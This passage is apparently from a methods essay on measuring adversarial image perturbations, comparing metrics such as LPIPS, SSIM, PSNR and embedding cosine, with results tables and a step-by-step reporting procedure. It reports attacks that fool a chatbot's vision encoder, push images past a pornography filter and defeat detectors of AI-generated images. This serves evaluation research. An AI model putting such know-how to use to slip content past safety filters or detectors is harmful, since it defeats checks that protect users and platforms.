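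LPIPS predicts such choices better than the older measures. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, selected 12,227 cases from BAPPS in which everyone made the same choice. LPIPS matched that choice in 92% of cases, SSIM in 81% and the L2 norm in 80%.

But LPIPS still has to give A and B either similar values or different ones. If people find A and B about equally noticeable, similar values would fit their visibility but hide the difference in their effect on a model. Different values would show that difference but misrepresent their visibility. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give a real example. Their attack on chatbot confidence has a mean LPIPS of 0.067, while a harmless two-pixel crop followed by resizing has 0.074. Those values may be a fair comparison of how the images look, but they don't show that one of the changes is an attack.

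LPIPS also has the usual weakness of networks, because an attacker can follow its gradient too. Ghildyal and Liu took the distorted picture that people had found closer to the reference and perturbed it until the metric preferred the other one. The projected gradient descent attack could change each value by just under 4 levels. The last two columns count only cases in which the metric had agreed with people before the attack:

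| Metric | Agreed with people | Reversed by projected gradient descent | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |

DISTS, another network-based metric, was about as robust to the gradient attack as the L2 norm, so this weakness varies a lot between designs. I put less weight on the one-pixel results because the pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, and a bright dot can be easy to see at that size. The researchers checked by eye that the perturbations were hard to notice, but they didn't run a new viewing experiment.

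Attacks on one metric also transfer to others. Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS by warping images slightly and then applying 20 small gradient steps. The resulting images reversed 43% of the correct rankings from a version of LPIPS built on a different network, 26% of those from SSIM and 12% of those from the L2 norm.

Training a metric on adversarial images doesn't solve this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on their human stealthiness ratings, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.978 with the ratings, well above PSNR's. They then took images with visible noise or faint perturbations and added a further change of at most 1.3 levels, designed to raise the predicted score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the strength of the original perturbation. A rise of 0.20 is enough to move an image from "annoying"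 to "slightly annoying", even though the image would look practically the same. They conclude that the predictor is suitable for evaluation after an attack but should not be used to guide the attack itself.

### How much hardening helps

Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to fix LPIPS by training its weights on attacked images. They first showed that changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 levels, could push the LPIPS of nearly all their test images above 0.5, where people supposedly see a difference. They call these changes nearly imperceptible, which seems doubtful because the limit is well above the usual 8 levels, so the high LPIPS scores may have been partly correct.

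R-LPIPS, the hardened version of LPIPS, gave the same images very small distances. The distance stayed below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself, but that threshold was set for LPIPS and may not mean the same thing after retraining has changed the weights. Agreement with human choices is a better test. When one of the two distorted pictures was attacked with a budget of 8/255, R-LPIPS agreed with people about 2 percentage points more often than LPIPS, averaged over six types of distortion. It did slightly worse on colourised pictures.

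R-LPIPS did much worse in a stronger test. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked the reference picture, which affects both comparisons at once. R-LPIPS matched the human choice in 72.8% of clean cases from BAPPS but in 7.0% under attack, with a budget of just 4/255.

Learned metrics are still useful for attacks that were not tuned against them. A low LPIPS is much weaker evidence of perceptual similarity when the attacker used LPIPS to shape the perturbation, for the same reason that a low cosine similarity on the attacked encoder is weak evidence that the attack works on other models.

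### Attack success rate

For a single deployed system with a fixed task, the attack success rate already shows what the model does, so there is little need for embedding cosine similarity. The cosine can't replace the success rate in that case.

The trouble is that a success rate belongs to one task and one decision rule. Croce and colleagues tested this kind of dependence, perhaps without meaning to, when they built a filter for pornographic images. It gives each image the class of the most similar reference image, by the cosine of their embeddings. They attacked it with a budget of 8/255, using a version of CLIP that they had trained to resist attacks:

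| Images | Correct with three classes | Correct with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, altered to pass as safe | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Safe, altered to pass as unsafe | 50.6% | 56.4% |

The three-class filter has an additional category for borderline images. Removing that category raises the share of correct answers by 6 to 8 percentage points when the encoder, attack method and budget stay the same. The direction of the attack matters even more, and neither difference comes from how visible the perturbations are.

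Success rates also become less informative near 0% or 100%. In the experiment by Malik and colleagues, CLIP got nearly every attacked image wrong, so a stronger attack could hardly lower its accuracy, though it could still move the embeddings further.

The embedding shift, by contrast, limits how much a perturbation can affect untested tasks. *LORE* proves a bound for two encoders' embeddings of the same image, and the same algebra works for one encoder's embeddings of a clean and a perturbed image. If the embedding moves by a fraction r of its length, its cosine with any label changes by at most 2r. A shift of 2% can change each label's cosine by at most 0.04, so a label that leads by more than 0.08 keeps its lead, whatever the other labels are. The bound is useful only for small shifts, so the success rate is still needed.

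### Robust encoders

One objection is that the two questions need separate measures only because today's encoders are flawed. If an encoder ignored every change that people can't see, a large shift in the embedding would at least imply a visible change. Retraining encoders on attacked images might produce such an encoder.

Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. This produced meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognizable picture with the right content when they used a robust version. Malik and colleagues found that the difference between how clean and attacked images respond to noise largely disappears in two robust versions of CLIP.

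Croce and colleagues then tested how well cosine similarity predicts human choices on two datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains generated images that differ in properties such as pose, perspective and the number of objects, while BAPPS contains small images with blur, noise and other distortions. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
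|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP, retrained without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, retrained with labels | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Robust training improved agreement with people even on clean images. This is surprising because such training usually lowers accuracy, as it did when the same models classified ordinary pictures. On NIGHTS, most of the agreement remains under attack, but the people in NIGHTS judged which image had more similar content. BAPPS is closer to the question of visible distortion, and on its attacked cases even the better robust encoder agrees with people only about a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing.

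Robust encoders also remain fairly easy to attack. The two that Malik and colleagues tested labelled only 26% and 50% of attacked images correctly. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) studies training objectives for encoders that also accept inputs such as sound and thermal images. One objective brought the embeddings of clean and attacked inputs closer together. Another gave good accuracy on clean data but moved the embeddings further apart for some inputs, including sound.

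Future encoders may do much better, but even a perfect one wouldn't answer both questions, because a good encoder should be insensitive to many changes that people can easily see. If someone brightens a photograph of a dog by 40 levels, crops it or applies a filter, the change is obvious but the picture still shows a dog, so the embedding should hardly move. Robust training can reduce the number of invisible changes with large effects, but it gives no reason to expect visible changes to have large effects. A robust encoder's cosine similarity also describes only that encoder. If a chatbot uses an ordinary version of CLIP, an attack can change its answers while barely moving the robust encoder's embedding.

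## How to combine the measures in one evaluation

A perturbation's visibility and its effect on a model need separate measures, so an evaluation has to draw one conclusion from several numbers. The table below gives all five measures for the four example perturbations. The values apply to a mostly mid-grey picture with light texture, where pixel values in an SSIM window have a standard deviation of about 10 levels.

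| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | PSNR | SSIM | Embedding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random signs) | 0.031 | 12.17 | 30.07 dB | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| B (signs chosen against an encoder) | 0.031 | 12.17 | 30.07 dB | about 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C (uniform brightening) | 0.031 | 12.17 | 30.07 dB | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| D (pale square) | 0.702 | 12.16 | 30.08 dB | at least 0.98 | 0.93 |

The cosines are invented, because real ones depend on the encoder. Those for A and B come from the earlier example, in which unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.30.

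L2 is practically the same for all four, and PSNR gives the same information as L2. L-infinity distinguishes D from the other three, SSIM separates C from A, and cosine similarity separates B from A. A report therefore needs L-infinity, SSIM, cosine similarity and either L2 or PSNR.

Without the L-infinity column, D would look almost as harmless as C, even though D's pale square is easy to notice. Of the four image measures, L-infinity matched human ratings worst, so it is more useful for flagging concentrated changes than for measuring how visible a perturbation is.

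### Joint thresholds

The simplest way to combine measures is to set a limit on each and require an image to meet all of them. Suppose the limits are an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255 and an SSIM of at least 0.95. Images A, B and C meet the L-infinity limit, and C and D meet the SSIM limit, so only C meets both.

Sharif and colleagues warn that combining conditions may not fix their flaws. Requiring an image to meet every limit can make a test sufficient, meaning that only images that look like the original pass. In this example, it rejects both the grainy image A and image D, which has the square. But if one limit wrongly rejects an image, adding more limits can't correct the error. The slightly shifted horse picture, for example, fails both limits even though it looks nearly identical to the original.

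Accepting images that meet at least one condition recovers some wrongly rejected images, but it also accepts every image that any single condition would wrongly accept. With the limits above, all four perturbations would pass.

The choice should depend on which error is worse. An attacker who claims stealth should require all the conditions, since a strict test makes the claim more credible. For a defender deciding which attacks to prepare for, leaving some out is the worse error, so the definition should be wider. Sharif and colleagues mention one that allows small shifts and rotations as well as small-norm changes. They also consider a separate limit for each picture. This would account for texture hiding noise, but doing it on a large scale would take a reliable automatic method or human feedback on every picture.

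Whatever the limits are, the evaluator has to count the individual images that meet all of them. If 60 of 100 images pass a visibility test and 60 pass a disruption test, the number that pass both can be anywhere from 20, if no image fails both, to 60, if the same images pass both. If the two results were independent, the expected number would be 36. It may well be lower, because a stronger perturbation tends to be both more disruptive and more visible.

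Averaging each measure separately can hide whether an attack kept SSIM high and changed the embedding on the same image. If an attack leaves half the images untouched (SSIM 1, cosine 1) and gives the other half an SSIM of 0.90 and a cosine of 0, the means are 0.95 and 0.50. Those means look like the results of a fairly stealthy and effective attack, but no image has both an SSIM of at least 0.95 and a changed embedding.

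### Weighted sums

Curl and colleagues plan to merge attack success, image quality and perturbation size into one composite score. The usual way to build such a score is a weighted sum, for example

score = w × SSIM + (1 − w) × (1 − cosine)

where w is the weight on SSIM and a higher score is better for the attacker. Consider two perturbations, P with an SSIM of 0.96 and a cosine of 0.60, and Q with an SSIM of 0.86 and a cosine of 0.45. P is harder to see by this measure and Q moves the embedding further.

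| Weight on SSIM | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| 0.6 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 0.7 | 0.792 | 0.767 |

The ranking reverses when the weight crosses 0.6, and the data give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that value. An author who sets the weight after seeing the results can therefore decide what ranks first.

The flip point also depends on the scale. If unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.30, correcting for this baseline changes the cosines to about 0.43 for P and 0.21 for Q and moves the flip point to about 0.68. At a weight of 0.65, the correction therefore changes the winner from P to Q.

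A high value on one term can also make up for complete failure on the other. With a weight of 0.85 on SSIM, an unaltered image scores 0.85, higher than Q's 0.81. Adding both PSNR and the L2 norm as extra terms counts the size of the change twice.

A weighted sum makes sense when the weights come from outside the experiment, such as a known penalty for each detected image and a known gain for each successful one. Otherwise it is better to keep the measures separate, or at least to show the result for a range of weights.

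### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison needs no weights. One perturbation dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of perturbations that no other perturbation dominates. P and Q are both on the front because each is better than the other on one measure. A third perturbation with an SSIM of 0.84 and a cosine of 0.50 is not on the front because Q is better on both measures, and no choice of weights would rank it ahead of Q.

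Repeated measures do no harm here, so adding PSNR next to L2 for images of one size changes nothing.

Ye and colleagues' benchmark of methods for protecting portraits is useful for such a comparison. Its table gives the SSIM between clean and protected faces, and the Fréchet distance between the generator's output and reference pictures. A portrait's owner wants both to be high. The Fréchet distance was 199.9 with unprotected pictures.

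| Method | SSIM, 4/255 | Fréchet distance, 4/255 | SSIM, 16/255 | Fréchet distance, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak | 0.968 | 274.5 | 0.640 | 448.9 |
| AdvDM | 0.959 | 269.8 | 0.619 | 403.4 |
| Mist | 0.955 | 284.9 | 0.603 | 438.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.953 | 265.9 | 0.595 | 422.4 |
| SDS | 0.953 | 277.2 | 0.619 | 442.5 |
| SimAC | 0.943 | 323.9 | 0.650 | 392.9 |
| FSGM | 0.934 | 279.6 | 0.692 | 362.4 |
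| ASPL | 0.932 | 289.0 | 0.605 | 416.7 |

At 4/255, the front consists of MetaCloak, Mist and SimAC. At 16/255, it consists of MetaCloak, SimAC and FSGM. Five of the eight methods drop out at each budget, which is a more useful result than the paper's conclusion that no single method dominates. MetaCloak is the least visible method at 4/255 on all four of the paper's visibility measures, but it ranks only sixth there by Fréchet distance. At 16/255 it ranks first. (The paper's conclusion credits SimAC with stealth at low budgets, which its own figures at 4/255 contradict.)

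The baseline also needs checking, because the appendix gives a second set of values for unprotected pictures, with a Fréchet distance of 283.1. Those values are exactly the averages of the eight methods at 4/255, so they are probably mislabelled. A reader who took 283.1 as the baseline would conclude that most of the methods gave no protection at that budget.

The Pareto front tends to grow with every new measure. Ye and colleagues also report BRISQUE, which estimates from a single image how distorted it looks. PhotoGuard has the highest BRISQUE at 16/255, so including BRISQUE puts it back on the front. With enough measures, nearly every method is on the front, which then no longer helps to choose between them. A lead of 0.001 in SSIM is also enough to keep a method on the front, even if that lead would vanish on another set of pictures. The evaluator should choose a few measures in advance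 and treat differences within the sampling error as ties.

### Matched comparisons and curves over budgets

P and Q are easier to compare if one of the two measures is the same for both. Suppose Q's attack, rerun with smaller budgets, gives a cosine of 0.68 at an SSIM of 0.95 and 0.76 at an SSIM of 0.97. Linear interpolation gives Q a cosine of about 0.72 at P's SSIM of 0.96. P's cosine is 0.60, so P's attack is more disruptive at equal SSIM.

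Any flaw in the matching measure carries over into the result. Matching on SSIM would give a large advantage to a patch like D.

Most papers match on the L-infinity budget instead, which doesn't make attacks equally visible or equally effective. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, show how misleading this can be. They made perturbations on one image classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on it and seven others. These are their results for seven existing attacks at 16/255. NIQE estimates how unnatural an image looks without using the original. Lower is better for NIQE, LPIPS and the Fréchet distance.

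| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.61 dB | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.92 dB | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 25.57 dB | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.89 dB | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.62 dB | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.10 dB | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.18 dB | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

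PGD (projected gradient descent) has the best PSNR and LPIPS at this budget, but it succeeds only about a third of the time. An earlier benchmark had concluded from such image-quality scores that plain PGD is stealthier than stronger attacks. Dai and colleagues repeated the attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared them at equal success rates. Stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets, and their images then scored better than PGD's. To succeed half the time, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255.

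Dai and colleagues also propose adding a penalty on the L-infinity norm to the search in these attacks. The L-infinity norm of the finished images usually stays at the budget, but other measures improve. For MI-FGSM, PSNR rises from 26.9 to 29.5 dB and LPIPS falls from 0.289 to 0.198, while success rises slightly to 44.2%. The researchers suggest that fewer values end up at the limit, which the L-infinity norm doesn't measure.

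For five of the seven attacks, the penalized version dominates the original on success and all nine of the paper's quality measures. The exceptions are PGD, whose Fréchet distance gets slightly worse, and OPS, which loses 0.44 percentage points of success. For MI-FGSM, the researchers also compared the two versions at equal success rates, and the penalized one still looked better by the measures they plotted. This suggests that the penalty does more than weaken the attack the way a smaller budget would.

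Plotting results over a range of budgets shows more than comparing attacks at one matched budget, because one attack can lead at small budgets and another at large ones. The curve also shows how little change an attack needs. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested budgets from 1/255 to 10/255 against three detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors generally did no better than chance by 3/255 or 4/255, which a test at only the usual 8/255 would not have shown.

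### When another measure adds information

Measures mostly repeat each other when a single attack gets stronger or weaker. They add information when the perturbations differ in kind.

Curl and colleagues found strong correlations between measures in their medical imaging study, which covers 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack and models. The rank correlation was −1.0000 between PSNR and L2, as expected for images of one size, and 0.975 between SSIM and PSNR. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, which is wide enough to inflate any correlation, so the 0.975 doesn't show that SSIM is redundant. A correlation computed within each budget would be a better test.

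The same study found almost no relation between attack success and the three image measures, with rank correlations of at most 0.07 in absolute value. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is a separate dimension. This is right in general, but their evidence for it is weak. They applied models trained on everyday photographs to medical images without further training, and counted any wrong label after the attack as a success. A model that has never learned the medical labels will also get most clean images wrong. With five to nine classes, guessing gives an error rate of 80% to 89%. This could explain why success against held-out convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% while the budget grew 16-fold. The error rate on clean images would show whether it does.

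LPIPS and SSIM diverge when comparing different kinds of attack. Demchenko and colleagues compared two attacks on one detector setup at 3/255. Both had an SSIM of about 0.96, so SSIM alone would not distinguish them, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. The attack with the higher LPIPS used LPIPS in its objective, though, so the gap may exaggerate the visible difference.

The opposite pattern appears in Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. Their attack uses a diffusion model to redraw parts of a picture. In one version against ResNet-50, SSIM was only 0.68 but LPIPS was a low 0.11. These images are much further from their originals than those of Demchenko and colleagues by SSIM, but closer by LPIPS. The pictures and settings differ, but a reversal this large is probably due to the kind of change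 each attack makes. Redrawn texture no longer lines up with the original pixel by pixel, which lowers SSIM, even though it may look much the same.

When Chen and colleagues moved gradually between two versions of their attack, SSIM, LPIPS and the Fréchet distance all got steadily worse, so one of the three would have been enough for that comparison.

A measure meant to capture how visible a perturbation is can also end up measuring the attack's success. In the results of Dai and colleagues, the Fréchet distance ranks the seven attacks in the same order as their success, while PSNR ranks them quite differently (the rank correlation between low PSNR and success is only 0.39). The Fréchet distance compares images through the features of the Inception classifier, and one of the attacked models is a version of Inception. It therefore probably measures, at least in part, how much the attacks disturb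 such networks. Using it as a visibility measure would penalize attacks for succeeding.

NIQE nearly reverses the Fréchet ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.75 over the same seven attacks. OPS is the worst by Fréchet distance and the best by NIQE. Averaging the two measures would mostly cancel them out. In the portrait benchmark, BRISQUE scores the generator's output from FSGM-protected pictures as less distorted than its output from unprotected ones, while the Fréchet distance and another quality measure indicate the opposite. When measures in the same group give opposite results, having a person check a few dozen images is likely to help more than adding another measure.

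### A procedure for reporting an attack

The order of these steps matters, because the early choices determine what the later numbers mean.

1. State the claim and the viewer. "No value changes by more than 8 levels" needs only arithmetic. "People can't tell the image from the original beside it" needs human evidence, and so does "people scrolling past take it for an ordinary photograph", but under different viewing conditions.

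2. Fix the budget before looking at the test images, along with every other setting. Dai and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty separately for each attack, to get the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images that they then used for the results. The bias is probably small with only one main setting to tune and so many images, but a separate tuning set would remove it. A curve should cover several budgets, with one chosen in advance for the headline result.

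3. Save each image in the format in which the model will receive it, reload it, and use the reloaded file from then on. Chen and colleagues give a good example of why. They adapted an older attack that moves an image along the border between two classes, as close as possible to the original. With 7,200 queries per image instead of 360, its images got closer to the originals, but the classifier's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. Many of the images returned to their true class when saved as 8-bit files. By contrast, the attack by Eddoubi and colleagues does not stop at the border, and saving its images as PNG files changed their success measure by at most 0.5 percentage points. If a website will compress the picture again, the evaluator should test that version too.

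4. Compute L-infinity, either L2 or PSNR, SSIM and the embedding cosine, and state the settings. These include the image size, the range of values, the treatment of colour, the SSIM window and the exact encoder. Dai and colleagues list the image size, software and value ranges behind their measures, which takes them one paragraph. For patches, add the lowest SSIM window score.

5. Run controls. The best random control is the attack's own perturbation with the sign of each change flipped at random. Unless a value would leave the range from 0 to 255, this keeps L-infinity, L2 and PSNR exactly the same. Eddoubi and colleagues used Gaussian noise, cut off at the attack's L-infinity budget. It scored 9.8% to 15.9% on their success measure, against 64.8% to 86.8% for the attack. The noise did not have the same L2 norm, but its typical size is about 72% of the budget, so the attack's L2 norm can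 be at most 1.4 times as large. That is unlikely to explain the gap. Harmless edits make useful controls too. Demchenko and colleagues plotted JPEG, blur and noise alongside their attacks. JPEG had a lower LPIPS than the attacks even though it left significant artefacts, a useful warning about reading a low LPIPS as invisibility.

6. Measure the effect on a held-out encoder, preferably one of a different type. Eddoubi and colleagues show how much this matters, using detectors of AI-generated images. Their success measure is the percentage drop in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI-generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. At 16/255, attacks on a known detector scored at least 93.7%. Attacks made on six detectors and tested on a seventh scored 54.7% to 97.6%. On nine detectors from outside the group, the scores ran from 12.6% to 81.1%. Leaving out one detector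 was often too easy a test because its relatives remained in the group. Perturbations made on one CLIP-based detector scored at least 77.6% on the other CLIP-based ones, but at most 5.5% on two convolutional networks. Averages that include the attacked model need the same caution. The success rates of Dai and colleagues include ResNet-50, and if PGD fooled it every time, PGD's average on the other seven models was about 22%, not 32%.

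7. Report distributions and joint counts. The median and the worst 5% of images say more than a mean. Eddoubi and colleagues give a standard deviation with each mean, and at 8/255 their LPIPS is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Since LPIPS can't be negative, some images probably lie far above the average. The outcome can also depend on the pictures more than on the method. Ye and colleagues found large differences between people's portraits, which they attribute mainly to the image generator's sensitivity to its training pictures, so rival methods should run on the same pictures. The joint count is the number of images that pass both the visibility and the disruption test. With 60 passes out of 100, its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

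8. Test with people if the claim is invisibility. Demchenko and colleagues describe both of their attacks as imperceptible to human observers but support this with LPIPS and SSIM, and they concede elsewhere that one attack becomes more apparent. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their nine measures are no substitute for human judgment. Eddoubi and colleagues take the most careful line. Besides declining to call any of their perturbations imperceptible, they describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as bounded worst cases with clearly measurable structural changes. An author without the means for a viewing experiment can do the same and claim a low measured distortion under stated settings.
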